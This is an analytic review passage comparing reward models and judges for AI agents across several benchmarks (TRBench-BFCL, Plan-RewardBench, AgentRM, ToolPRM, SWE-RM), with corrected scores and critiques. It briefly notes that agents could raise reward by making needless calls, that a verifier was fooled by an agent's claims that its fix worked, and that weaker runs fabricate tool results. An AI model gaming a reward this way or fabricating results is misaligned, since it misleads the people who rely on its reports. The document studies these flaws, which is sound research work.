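IBM's benchmark, FC-RewardBench, covers only single-turn requests, and Li and colleagues considered its wrong answers too easy for strong judges. Their replacement, TRBench-BFCL, has 2,983 pairs from 1,397 tasks in BFCL, and one of its nine parts is multi-turn. Its wrong answers come from seven strong models. The training data excludes BFCL's tasks, so the benchmark tests transfer to new tasks. It tests transfer to new agents less well, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied answers for both training and testing.

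The best ToolRM, built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Thinking, judged 71.9% of all pairs correctly. Claude 4 Sonnet, the best prompted judge, reached 64.2%, and OpenAI's o3 reached 59.4%. The best scalar model, InternLM2-7B-Reward, was not trained specifically for tool use but still judged 71.2% of pairs correctly, 21 fewer pairs than ToolRM. Based on results like this, Li and colleagues suggest that scalar models may transfer to tool use better than generative ones when neither has been trained specifically for it.

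The scoring rule undermines that comparison. A judge that writes a verdict sees each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and gets credit only if it is right both times. Random guessing therefore scores 25%. A scalar model scores each answer separately, so the order cannot matter, and random guessing scores 50%. A verdict-writing judge that always chose the first answer would score 0%.

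A rough correction is possible. Suppose a written judge knows the answer to some pairs and flips a coin each time on the others. If its reported score is *S*, its accuracy on a single reading of each pair is

$$a = \frac{1 + 2S}{3}$$

This turns 25% into 50%, as it should. The table applies the correction to written judges and leaves the scalar models unchanged.

| Judge | All pairs, reported | All pairs, corrected | Multi-turn, reported | Multi-turn, corrected |
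|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ToolRM | 71.9 | 81.2 | 52.1 | 68.1 |
| The same model before training | 57.6 | 71.7 | 33.5 | 55.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.2 | 76.2 | 41.0 | 60.7 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward (scalar) | 71.2 | 71.2 | 61.2 | 61.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 70.2 | 70.2 | 59.8 | 59.8 |

On these estimates, the apparent advantage of scalar models disappears. Claude 4 Sonnet is ahead of both scalar models overall, and ToolRM's lead over the better one grows from less than one point to ten. The paper supports its suggestion by comparing Skywork-Reward with Skywork-Critic, a generative model trained on similar data. The 70-billion-parameter Skywork-Critic has a reported score of 60.3%, below the much smaller Skywork-Reward's 70.2%, but the correction raises it to 73.5%.

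The coin-flip assumption may be wrong. An unsure judge might make the same mistake in both orders, in which case the correction is too generous. To match InternLM2, Claude 4 Sonnet would need at least 14% of its verdicts to change when the answers swap places, since half of those would be right on a single reading. Li and colleagues report only the combined score, not the share of reversed verdicts that would show whether Claude meets this condition.

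The same uncertainty affects the multi-turn results. Most leading prompted judges scored between 35% and 41% on that part of the benchmark, well above the 25% they would get by guessing. ToolRM's 52.1% is below both scalar models' reported scores but above their corrected ones. Multi-turn pairs are hard for every type of judge, partly because each candidate contains all the calls from one turn but not the results the agent saw between them.

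Li and colleagues take the rise from 33.5% to 52.1% as evidence that the judge learned more than its training rule, because BFCL decides multi-turn success from the final state and the responses. This is plausible, but training also rewarded the judge for ignoring the order of the answers. A judge that became more consistent would score higher even if it were no better at telling good answers from bad, and the reported figures do not separate the two effects.

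The overall average also depends heavily on one kind of request. The published percentages imply that 1,283 of the 2,983 pairs come from user-contributed requests with several functions to choose from. ToolRM scored 66.0% on these and InternLM2 65.2%. If all nine parts of the benchmark are weighted equally, ToolRM's reported lead over InternLM2 widens to 5.4 points (79.8% against 74.4%), even without the correction.

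The team released its data and the trained judges in November 2025, according to the project's code page. The version published in July 2026, *ToolRM: Towards Agentic Tool-Use Reward Modeling*, uses the same 30,000 pairs to train both scalar and generative models. This is a better way to compare the two types than setting ToolRM against older scalar models. The largest gain from training rises from 14.3 to 17.9 points in this version, which also trains agents by reinforcement learning with ToolRM as the source of reward.

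### Selecting and correcting calls

Li and colleagues also tested whether the judge improves an agent's calls on 823 tasks from ACEBench, another function-calling benchmark. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without a reasoning mode wrote up to 16 answers to each task, and the judge picked one from the full list. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Use of the judge | Gain over no judge | Gain over the same judge before training |
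|---|---|---|
| Picking one of 16 answers | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Writing a critique for the agent to act on | 11.4 | 2.0 |

Training the judge accounts for a small part of either gain, 1.3 points (about 11 of 823 tasks) in one case and 2.0 points (about 16 tasks) in the other. Most of the improvement came from adding a second model that reasons before it answers, and the untrained judge was already such a model.

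Correction probably helped more than selection because a critique can point out an error that appears in every sample, and it may nearly give the agent the answer. ToolRM was trained only on pairs, so its useful critiques of single answers are modest evidence that its training transfers to a new task. Training also cut the average length of those critiques from 3,211 tokens to 1,111.

### Comparing whole runs

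Each of these tests concerns one response or one turn. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu et al., April 2026) introduced Plan-RewardBench, in which judges compare two whole runs of the same task. The judge receives the tool descriptions, the conversation, and every call and result. The benchmark has 1,171 pairs in four families.

| Family | Pairs | Average turns | Typical faults in the worse run |
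|---|---|---|---|
| Safety refusal | 51 | 8.3 | Helps with a harmful request, or refuses only after giving some help |
| Tool irrelevance or unavailability | 275 | 2.2 | Makes a needless call, or claims a tool result that does not exist |
| Complex planning | 484 | 7.1 to 20.9, by difficulty | Repeats calls, leaves part of the task undone, or keeps to a plan that the user has changed |
| Error recovery | 361 | 15.4 | Repeats a failed call unchanged, gives up early, or invents a result |

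The tasks come from Toucan, a collection of agent runs with real tools and recorded results. Wang and colleagues ran several models on each task with different settings, and 70% of the benchmark consists of unedited runs from these models. Another 22% are good runs in which a model rewrote a small part of the agent's text to introduce one fault, without changing the tool calls or results. In the remaining 8%, a program inserted errors such as a dropped budget limit or a wrong sum. These edits, along with controls for length and format, make it harder for a judge to pick the better run by its style.

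A panel that drew on Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 gave each run three scores from 1 to 5, using separate instructions for each family. The researchers took the median, sent runs with large disagreements for further review and discarded those that stayed unclear. They paired high-scoring runs with lower-scoring ones, including runs only one point apart, and kept a pair only if a model confirmed the order when comparing the two runs directly.

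Two people then judged 291 of the pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.71 on complex planning to 0.86 on safety refusal, which shows that people can answer the questions consistently. The paper does not report how often their judgments matched the panel's labels, which is what would validate the benchmark.

The labels also measure more than success. Under the planning instructions, a flawless run scores 5, while a complete and correct run with one or two redundant calls scores 4. Both runs in a pair can therefore have done what the user asked. A pure outcome reward model would have no basis for choosing between them, and its errors there would not measure its ability to recognise success.

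### Small gaps between types of judge

Wang and colleagues tested 21 judges: 6 scalar models, 3 generative reward models and 12 prompted judges. They also showed each pair in both orders to judges that write a verdict, but averaged the two results, so random guessing gives 50% for every type of judge. The table shows percent accuracy for some of the judges. The average is over the benchmark's seven parts.

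| Judge | Type | Average | Multi-turn planning, hard | Error recovery | Safety refusal | Tool irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | Prompted | 70.0 | 68.8 | 73.8 | 55.9 | 63.7 |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 69.2 | 65.0 | 69.8 | 58.5 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5 | Prompted | 68.5 | 45.8 | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Prompted | 67.4 | 60.2 | 68.7 | 57.4 | 60.3 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Scalar | 67.0 | 66.2 | 67.1 | 54.9 | 62.9 |
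| RRM-32B | Generative | 66.5 | 62.1 | 67.2 | 60.3 | 61.2 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 52.8 | 49.1 | 49.3 | 54.9 | 56.9 |

The best prompted judge leads the best scalar model by less than one point on average. The average gives the 51 safety pairs as much weight as the 361 error-recovery pairs, so the scalar model would have led if it had judged three more safety pairs correctly.

Two models' results in the table support the suspicion about TRBench-BFCL's scoring. InternLM2 beat RRM-32B by 6.7 points on that benchmark, which required written judges to be right in both orders, but leads by only half a point on Plan-RewardBench, which averages the two orders. The scoring rule would produce a change in this direction, but the tasks also differ, so the rule may not explain all of it.

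Differences within a type are much larger. On safety refusal, prompted judges ranged from 40.7% to 84.8%, while no scalar model exceeded 59%. GPT-5 had the highest safety score but did no better than chance on the hard multi-turn planning tasks. GPT-5.1, a closely related model, helped write the labels, which may have raised GPT-5's safety score but did not help it with planning.

Wang and colleagues also examined what misled the judges. On tasks that needed no tool, judges often chose a run with unnecessary calls over a direct answer, a bias similar to the IBM model's preference for making a call. When a call failed, they tended to reward any retry, even one that repeated the call exactly. When the user changed a request halfway through, weaker judges often preferred the run that completed the original plan. An agent trained on these judgments could raise its reward by making more calls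 without helping the user more.

### Longer runs

The runs in Plan-RewardBench take from 2 to 64 turns. Measured in turns, accuracy does not fall steadily with length.

| Turns | Prompted judges | Scalar models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2 | 56.8 |
| 6–15 | 62.5 | 58.0 |
| 16–20 | 71.8 | 64.8 |
| 21–30 | 64.2 | 57.8 |
| 31 or more | 65.8 | 52.0 |

The shortest runs are hard partly because many come from the tool-irrelevance family, where two runs can differ by a single unnecessary call. Beyond 30 turns, scalar models perform close to chance, while prompted judges remain well above it.

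Measuring length in tokens gives nearly the opposite impression. Wang and colleagues report that accuracy is fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and drops sharply above 32,000, where several judges do worse than chance. Accuracy falls most steeply for prompted judges, which they attribute to having to fit two runs into one input. Scalar models, which take one run at a time, decline more gradually.

The collapse above 32,000 tokens is probably based on few cases. The longest single run in the benchmark has fewer than 30,000 tokens, including tool descriptions, and the averages for the seven parts are between about 1,200 and 6,600, so only pairs of exceptionally long runs can exceed 32,000. The result is a reason to test comparative judges on longer runs, but it is not enough to establish where they fail. Software engineering runs are often many times longer than these, so two of them may not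 fit into a judge's input.

### Picking the best of four runs

Wang and colleagues also compared some of the judges with a programmed success check. A Qwen3-32B agent made four attempts at each task in version 4 of BFCL, each judge picked one attempt per task, and BFCL's own evaluator scored the picks.

| Selection | Overall | Agentic tasks | Multi-turn tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random run | 49.3 | 22.1 | 48.5 |
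| Llama-3.2-8B (prompted) | 49.4 | 22.3 | 48.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (scalar) | 52.1 | 25.4 | 50.8 |
| RRM-32B (generative) | 52.4 | 25.6 | 51.1 |
| Qwen-Plus (prompted) | 55.1 | 28.1 | 53.8 |
| Perfect selector | 61.5 | 33.8 | 59.4 |

Qwen-Plus achieved 48% of the gain available over a random pick, and Skywork-Reward-V2 achieved 23%. The two were only 3.5 points apart on Plan-RewardBench, so modest differences in benchmark score may matter a good deal in use. But only five judges were compared, and one was close to chance on both measures, so there is still little evidence that the benchmark predicts how well a judge selects.

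In the multi-turn column, Skywork-Reward-V2 raised the score by 2.3 points over a random pick, although it is a general scalar model with no special training in function calls. In IBM's results, by contrast, selection lowered the multi-turn scores of several agents. Skywork-Reward-V2 chose among finished runs, with the results of each call included in its input, whereas IBM's ToolRM chose each call before it ran. The comparison is indirect because the agents and BFCL versions differ, but it is consistent with the explanation that IBM's model lacked information about the effects of its choices. Neither ToolRM was among the 21 judges in Plan-RewardBench, so its results do not show whether training on single responses helps a judge evaluate whole runs.

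## AgentRM: one reward model across nine environments

Neither ToolRM had to score whole runs in held-out environments. Xia and colleagues tested this in 2025 with AgentRM. They trained a reward model on runs from three text environments, then used it to choose among runs in those three and six others. (VeriCUA raises the same question for graphical environments.)

The agent and the reward model were both versions of Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from 2024 that is far weaker than current agents. The scores are therefore out of date, but few later studies test transfer between environments as directly as AgentRM does.

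### Three ways to build the scorer

The training environments were Webshop (online shopping), Alfworld (household tasks) and Sciworld (science experiments). Xia and colleagues fine-tuned the agent on a quarter of the available expert runs, then let it explore the roughly 12,000 other tasks to produce data for the reward model. They compared three variants.

The first variant learns from step values estimated by tree search. Each task gets a tree of partial runs, which grows over 40 rounds. A round starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the next state *s* with the highest value of

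$$V(s) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(\text{parent})}{1+N(s)}}, \qquad c = 0.5$$

*V* is the state's estimated value and *N* counts visits, so the search favours states that look promising or that it has rarely visited. From the state it reaches, the agent samples up to five next actions and plays each one through to the end. The environment's final rewards then update the values of all the earlier states on that branch. The reward model learns to predict these values from the run up to step *t*, by minimising the squared error:

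$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big(\hat V(s_t) - V(s_t)\big)^2$$

The second variant learns only from final outcomes, using 16 complete runs per task. It defines the reward for an action *a*ₜ as a log-ratio:

$$r_t = \beta \ln\frac{p(a_t)}{q(a_t)}, \qquad \beta = 0.05$$

*p* is the probability that the trained model assigns to the action given the run so far, and *q* is the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to it. An action that training has made twice as likely gets a reward of 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035. These step rewards add up to the score of the whole run, so fitting that score to the final outcome also divides the credit among the steps.

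The third variant is a prompted judge. An untrained Llama-3-8B receives all the candidate runs and picks one.

The first variant performed best. It learns the values of unfinished runs, so it is not a pure outcome model. Xia and colleagues call it a process reward model, although its values come entirely from final rewards and it gives each finished run one score in best-of-*n* selection. The study does not compare it with an ordinary outcome model, in which the same network is trained to predict the final reward of complete runs. The first variant's lead over the second could therefore come from the step values, the larger amount of exploration or the different form of the reward.

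### Results by environment

The table compares one greedy run by Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning to the one each variant selected from five sampled runs. Most scores are the average percentage of a task that the agent completed, not the percentage of tasks it solved.

| Environment | Test tasks | One greedy run | Step values | Outcomes only | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webshop (training) | 200 | 57.8 | 62.4 | 60.5 | 55.6 |
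| Alfworld (training) | 134 | 51.1 | 67.7 | 61.8 | 59.0 |
| Sciworld (training) | 90 | 48.5 | 50.1 | 35.4 | 29.3 |
| Babyai (moving through rooms) | 112 | 52.1 | 70.6 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| Jericho (text adventures) | 20 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 20.3 |
| Pddl (planning games) | 60 | 37.7 | 33.3 | 26.0 | 22.9 |
| Maze | 25 | 52.0 | 80.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| ToolQuery (looking up facts) | 60 | 76.1 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 83.1 |
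| ToolOperation (to-do lists, spreadsheets) | 40 | 41.6 | 43.9 | 38.8 | 41.9 |
| Overall, weighted by number of tasks | 741 | 52.7 | 61.5 | 54.7 | 52.1 |

More than half of the test tasks come from the training environments, so the overall score reflects more than transfer. Under the same weighting, the first variant gains about 10 points across the six held-out environments, slightly more than the 8 points it gains in the training environments.

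Two thirds of that gain comes from Babyai, which Xia and colleagues note resembles Alfworld and Sciworld. Most of the rest comes from Maze, with seven more of the 25 mazes solved. In the other four held-out environments together, the gain is about 2 points. On ToolOperation, 2.3 points amounts to less than one extra task.

The second variant's lead over the prompted judge comes entirely from the training environments. On the held-out environments, both score about 53, so learning from outcomes in three environments gave no advantage over an untrained judge there.

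The loss on Pddl may come from sampling rather than from the reward model preferring bad runs. Best-of-5 selects from sampled runs, which may be worse on average than the greedy run, and the study does not report the score of a random pick. All three variants lose points on Pddl, and two lose more than 13 points on Sciworld, which suggests that sampling itself lowered scores there.

Two other results support this. Xia and colleagues tested the first variant on pairs of states in which the agent had made clearly different amounts of progress. It ranked 65% of the Pddl pairs correctly, which is better than chance. The variant's Pddl score also rose with the number of candidate runs.

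The prompted judge ranked 71% of the Pddl state pairs correctly but picked worse runs than the trained model. Accuracy at comparing two states is evidently a poor predictor of how well a judge chooses among five full runs, which may not all fit into a small model's input.

### One training environment, new wording and new agents

Xia and colleagues also fine-tuned on one environment at a time and measured the effect on the others. Fine-tuning the agent improved performance only in the training environment, while fine-tuning the reward model also improved performance in most of the others. A reward model trained on all three environments beat the single-environment models in most cases. The reward model trained only on Alfworld was the weakest single-environment model, perhaps because Alfworld's training reward indicates only success or failure, whereas the other two environments reward partial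 progress.

Another experiment reworded the list of actions in Alfworld, for example by changing "go to" to "move to" or "take X from Y" to "from Y take X". The table shows success rates.

| System | Original wording | Average over four rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-FLAN (fine-tuned agent, trained on Alfworld) | 67.2 | 38.2 |
| AgentGym (fine-tuned agent, trained on Alfworld) | 61.9 | 37.5 |
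| AgentRefine (fine-tuned agent, not trained on Alfworld) | 44.8 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3-8B with AgentRM | 54.5 | 51.3 |

The first two agents had evidently memorised Alfworld's phrasing. AgentRM's performance barely dropped, but the agent it guided had never trained on Alfworld and so had not memorised the phrasing. Without a result for that agent alone, it is unclear how much of the stability comes from the reward model. AgentRefine was about as successful as AgentRM on the reworded tasks with a single run.

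The published averages include a fifth condition, in which the researchers retrained without Alfworld data. AgentRM's scores in this condition are identical to its original ones, which would be surprising if the researchers had also retrained its reward model, because that model had trained on Alfworld. The averages above therefore exclude this condition.

The reward model transferred well to some stronger agents. With Llama-3-70B, best-of-5 raised the overall score from 62.4 to 74.9, a larger gain than with the 8B agent. Most of the improvement came from the training environments, where the weighted gain was about 16 points, compared with 7 in the held-out ones.

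With AgentRM, Qwen2.5-14B gained 7.2 points on average, but its ToolQuery score fell from 80.0 to 48.3. The paper doesn't explain this drop.

### Training the scorer or training the agent

Xia and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a reward model transfers better than fine-tuning an agent. Fine-tuning teaches an agent to produce particular sequences of words, which can suppress valid actions that were missing from the training runs. A reward model only has to predict how well a run is going, which should depend less on exact wording.

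Their results support the first half of this argument, since fine-tuning made two agents, AgentGym and ATLAS, worse at unfamiliar games. Both were fine-tuned on seven of the nine environments, all but Jericho and Pddl. With one run each, AgentGym scored 12.9 on Jericho and 16.6 on Pddl, and ATLAS scored 18.2 and 15.8, while the original Llama-3-8B scored 22.5 and 37.7.

The second half is harder to assess because the main comparison gives the reward model five runs to choose from and each fine-tuned agent only one. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent runs, so even a mediocre selector can look impressive. A fair test would give every agent five runs and a selector. The study comes close to this once, with AgentGen, a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on synthetic tasks. With five runs and the same reward model, AgentGen scored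 44.4 and the original model scored 61.5. But AgentGen was also worse with one run, so this is further evidence against that fine-tuning recipe, not a direct comparison between training a reward model and training an agent.

With a single run, AgentRefine beat best-of-5 with AgentRM on Jericho (32.3 to 30.0) and Pddl (37.8 to 33.3). The paper's claim that AgentRM beats the top general agent by 4 points depends on which agent it is compared with. The 4 points match the gap between AgentGym, at 59.3, and a more compute-intensive form of AgentRM, at 63.3, which scores partial runs and extends only the best. ATLAS scored 64.9, although it was trained on most of the test environments.

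These fine-tuned agents all date from 2025 or earlier, and AgentRM leaves training the agent with reinforcement learning to future work. Later results with reinforcement learning are more favourable to training the agent. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) reports that an agent trained in a simulated customer-support environment improved on three outside benchmarks. On Toolathlon, whose tasks include managing servers and grading coursework, its success rate rose from 18.8% to 25.6%. *Agent-World* (2026) reports improvements across 23 benchmarks after training in many tool environments, and the gains grew with the variety of environments. Poor transfer therefore seems to result from narrow imitation rather than from training agents in general.

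A trained agent also needs only one run per task, whereas best-of-*n* needs several runs from the same starting state. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* that such repeated runs may be impractical when an agent works directly on someone's computer, because there is only one machine to act on.

### Later tests of transfer and prompted judges

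The clearest later test is of Precog-RM, which failed on unseen benchmarks, a less encouraging result than AgentRM's. Gill and colleagues trained the model on different combinations of three benchmarks: Tau2-Bench (customer service), BFCL and AgentClinic (medical diagnosis). The table shows its AUC on held-out tasks.

| Training data | Tau2-Bench | BFCL | AgentClinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark only | 0.923 | 0.879 | 0.793 |
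| Both other benchmarks, but not this one | 0.816 | 0.763 | 0.623 |
| All three benchmarks | 0.908 | 0.870 | 0.789 |
| No training | 0.829 | 0.807 | 0.678 |

Training on only the other two benchmarks made the model perform worse than it did with no training. Including the target benchmark in the training data fixed this, and adding the other two did little harm.

Precog-RM may transfer less well than AgentRM because it is much smaller and takes only numerical summaries of each action and observation as input. AgentRM is adapted from a full language model and can use that model's general knowledge. The two studies also use different measures, so their results do not contradict each other. But AgentRM's gains were also small in the environments least like its training data, and both results suggest that it is worth collecting at least some runs from any environment where the reward model will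 be used.

Precog-RM was more useful in reinforcement learning within a familiar environment. Gill and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter agent on Tau2-Bench's retail tasks. They stopped a run early when Precog-RM predicted the outcome with at least 80% confidence, and used the prediction as the reward. In one setup, this cut training compute by 47%. The agent's success rate rose from 20.8% to 31.9%, compared with 35.0% when every run finished and received its true reward.

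Prompted judges have improved since AgentRM's 8-billion-parameter judge did worse than no selection. Bhandari and colleagues had one model propose four or eight actions at each turn and another pick one to run. On Terminal-Bench, this raised success by 5–10% without training the selector. Only the chosen action runs, so the method needs just one copy of the environment.

However, the selectors were stronger than the agents they guided. Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash solve about 88% and 82% of the tasks on their own, compared with 47% and 73% for the two agents. Part of the gain may therefore come from the selector's own ability to solve the tasks, and a user who can afford to call it at every turn could use it as the agent instead.

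### Do outcome rewards punish good steps?

AgentRM's best variant learned from steps, so outcome scores may not be the right target. *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* argues that outcome scores send the wrong signal when a good call occurs in a failed run. In its example, a user asks for the paternal grandfather of a French nobleman. The agent sensibly searches for the man's father first, but then gives the father's name as the answer. An outcome reward penalises the search along with the wrong answer.

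This is true of a single run but not necessarily of the average. Suppose half of an agent's runs include the good search, and 40% of these succeed, compared with 10% of the others. The average success rate is 25%, so runs with the good search do 15 points better than average, even though most of them fail. Over many runs, training will still favour the search. Outcome rewards are therefore noisy, but they don't systematically penalise good steps. The noise matters more in long runs, where one result is used as feedback on many decisions.

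The paper's Tool-call Reward Model reduces the noise by scoring whether each call was both necessary and well made. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, labeled 10,000 runs, and the researchers used these labels to train a 3-billion-parameter scorer. They then trained a question-answering agent by reinforcement learning with different rewards. The table shows average accuracy.

| Reward | Three sets of simpler questions | Four sets of multi-step questions | All seven sets |
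|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 42.4 | 25.5 | 32.8 |
| Outcome reward model | 45.5 | 18.2 | 29.9 |
| Call scores combined into one score per run | 42.1 | 27.2 | 33.6 |
| Answer check plus separate call scores | 46.0 | 26.6 | 34.9 |

The outcome reward model did better than the programmed answer check on simpler questions, but its results on multi-step questions made it worse overall. This fits the idea that a whole run becomes harder to judge as the number of steps grows. The third row shows that one score per run can still work if the scorer has learned to judge individual calls, much as in AgentRM's best variant.

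The best result combined the call scores with the answer check. Of the four weights tested for the call scores with this training method, two gave lower accuracy than the answer check alone. With GRPO, comparing the scores of all calls in a group taught the agent to make fewer calls, because later calls tended to score lower. Comparing calls only with others from the same turn reduced this problem.

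### Scoring the parts of a call

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ToolPRM*, divide the problem further by scoring decisions within a single response. Their process reward model scores the choice of function, each parameter and its value, each complete call, and finally the whole list of calls. They compared it with an outcome model trained on the same responses but using only the final verdict on each.

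ToolPRM was 99.38% accurate at judging whether a whole response was correct, and the outcome model was 98.39% accurate. On about 66,000 test responses, ToolPRM made roughly 410 errors and the outcome model made 1,060. The step labels clearly helped even with judging the whole response. But the test responses came from the same datasets and the same two generators as the training data, so the result is little evidence of transfer.

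The difference also appeared when the models guided function calling. The table shows average accuracy on BFCL's single-turn tasks for three sizes of Hammer2.1, a model specialised in function calling.

| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 82.8 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| Outcome model picks a finished response | 83.9 | 86.0 | 87.4 |
| ToolPRM guides the search | 85.6 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

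With the two larger generators, the outcome model made results worse despite its high measured accuracy. Lin and colleagues suggest that sampling introduces small errors that ruin a whole call. ToolPRM can discard a call as soon as it contains a wrong function name or value, whereas an outcome model can only choose among finished responses. ToolPRM therefore has two advantages in this comparison, better labels and earlier intervention. Using it only to rank finished responses would separate their effects.

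Early rejection suits function calls because a model cannot correct a wrong value later in the same call. In a longer run, an agent can often recover from a mistake, so rejecting every run with a bad step could discard some that would have succeeded.

### The cost of step labels

Step scoring looks better in all three studies, but its labels are uncertain and can be harder to produce. AgentRM's tree search may need up to 200 continuations per task, compared with 16 complete runs for the outcome-trained variant. Merging identical actions and reusing earlier continuations reduces the number. The search also has to return the environment to intermediate states, which is easy in a text game but hard once an agent has sent an email or changed a live database.

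The resulting values are estimates, and Xia and colleagues kept states with as few as three visits. With three independent pass-or-fail results and a true success rate of 50%, the estimate would typically be off by about 29 percentage points. The value also depends on the agent that continues the run. A sensible step may receive a low value because a weak agent usually fails afterwards, but the same step could deserve a high value if a stronger agent continued from it.

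ToolPRM avoids this problem by comparing each part of a call with reference answers. Its labels are easy to produce once those answers exist, but they may penalise correct alternatives, as IBM's labels do. The Tool-call Reward Model uses labels generated by another model. People checked 100 of its labelled runs and found the labels 89% accurate for both necessity and quality.

A learned outcome model may be unnecessary for reinforcement learning when a program can check success. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) leaves learned reward models out of its Alfworld comparison because they need extra training and a program can already verify the outcome. The strongest published method listed in that comparison, RLVMR, adds a hand-designed reward for intermediate steps. Step feedback can therefore be useful without a learned scorer if someone knows the environment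 well enough to write the rules.

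## SWE-RM: scoring software engineering runs without running tests

Most research on software engineering agents uses tasks from GitHub, a site where developers share code. The agent receives a copy of a project and an issue, which is a bug report or feature request, and must produce a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. Unit tests, short programs that each check one behaviour, then determine whether the patch works. Because programmers already write such tests, software engineering might seem to need learned outcome models least.

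OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task comes with two sets of tests, both hidden from the agent. One set fails on the original code and passes if the patch resolves the issue. The other passes on the original code and should still pass after the patch, so a patch that breaks something else counts as a failure. Most results below come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such tasks that OpenAI released in 2024 after software engineers screened them.

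Tests are hard to run at scale because each project needs a machine with the right versions of the software it depends on. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, prepared 2,438 training tasks from 11 Python projects. This took about 200 hours of human labour and 10,000 hours of processor time, and the environments occupy 6 terabytes. Many projects also have no test for the issue being fixed. A reward model avoids both problems by scoring the agent's run without tests.

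### Two forerunners

Pan and colleagues trained such a reward model on 2,636 runs, half of which passed the tests. Some runs came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and others from the agent that the model would later judge. That agent solved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified with one run per task. When the reward model picked from 16 runs per task, the figure rose to 32.0%, about halfway to the 42.8% that a perfect selector would have reached. With eight candidates, a version trained on both kinds of run reached about 27%, while one trained only on GPT-4o and Claude runs levelled off around 22%.

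*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of choosing among the same 26 runs per task. In the first, a language model agent examined the project and wrote new tests for the issue. In the second, a separate 14-billion-parameter model was trained to score the runs.

| Method | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| One run | 34.4 |
| Learned score picks | 42.8 |
| Generated and existing tests pick | 43.7 |
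| Both together | 51.0 |
| Perfect selector | 64.4 |

The combined method keeps the runs with the highest learned scores, then narrows these to the ones that do best on the project's existing tests. It ranks the remaining runs by the number of generated tests they pass plus the learned score, which lies between 0 and 1 and so only breaks ties.

The combination works because the two methods fail in different ways. On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the generated tests could distinguish the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked wrong ones. On a few tasks, up to 10% of the tests accepted wrong patches and rejected correct ones. The learned model could be misled by the agent's own commentary. In one failed run that it scored as a success, it gave most attention to passages where the agent said the fix worked.

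Jain and colleagues conclude that the learned model relies more on such remarks than on the patch, mainly because selection performance fell from 42.8% to 37.6% when the model received only the patch. But the rest of a run also contains legitimate evidence, such as the output of programs the agent ran. Removing only the agent's thoughts lowered performance by 1.4 points, or 7 of the 500 tasks, so the commentary probably accounts for a small part of the difference.

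### How SWE-RM scores a run

In December 2025, Shum and colleagues, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba's Qwen team, described SWE-RM, which uses the same kind of score with far more data. It has 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active per token. The input is the whole run, followed by the final patch and a question about whether the assistant resolved the user's request. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO, so probabilities of 0.60 for YES and 0.20 for NO give a score of 0.75.

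SWE-RM produces a single token, so scoring is fast, but the developer gets no explanation. Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) criticise this kind of score in *SWE-World* as a black box that long, noisy runs can mislead. Their reward model writes a simulated test report before giving its verdict, but its task is easier because its input includes the hidden tests and a correct patch.

To train SWE-RM, Shum and colleagues collected more than 400,000 runs by two Qwen3-Coder models (Max and the smaller Flash) and Claude Sonnet 4. About 100,000 of these were usable. They came from roughly 170 projects, compared with 11 for the SWE-Gym verifier. The researchers labeled each run by executing the tests that a correct solution should change from failing to passing, so SWE-RM avoids the need for tests only once it is trained. The agents still need a working environment to run code while they solve a task.

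### Two reward models that select equally well

The central experiment in the SWE-RM paper compares two earlier versions of the model, called A and B. Shum and colleagues trained each on 20,000 runs and used it to select among an agent's runs on SWE-bench Verified. Selection with A raised the success rate by 4.7 points and selection with B by 4.5. By the usual standard, the two were equally good. But when each supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, the agent trained with A improved smoothly, while training with B became unstable and collapsed. (One sentence in the paper attributes the misleading rewards to A, but its figures show that they came from B.)

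An invented example shows how this can happen. Two reward models, P and Q, score the same six runs of one task. The last column gives each run's GRPO advantage, computed from Q's scores.

| Run | Result | Score from P | Score from Q | Advantage from Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0.9 | 0.9 | +1.33 |
| 2 | Success | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.57 |
| 3 | Success | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.95 |
| 4 | Failure | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.95 |
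| 5 | Failure | 0.2 | 0.7 | +0.57 |
| 6 | Failure | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.33 |

Both models score run 1 highest, so both select a successful run. Selection uses only the highest score, but reinforcement learning uses all six. If Q supplied the reward, training would give the agent the wrong signal on four of the six runs, discouraging two successes and encouraging two failures.

The difference shows up in AUC, the fraction of success-failure pairs in which the success scores higher. There are nine such pairs here. P scores the success higher in all nine, so its AUC is 1. Q does so in five, so its AUC is 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from random scoring.

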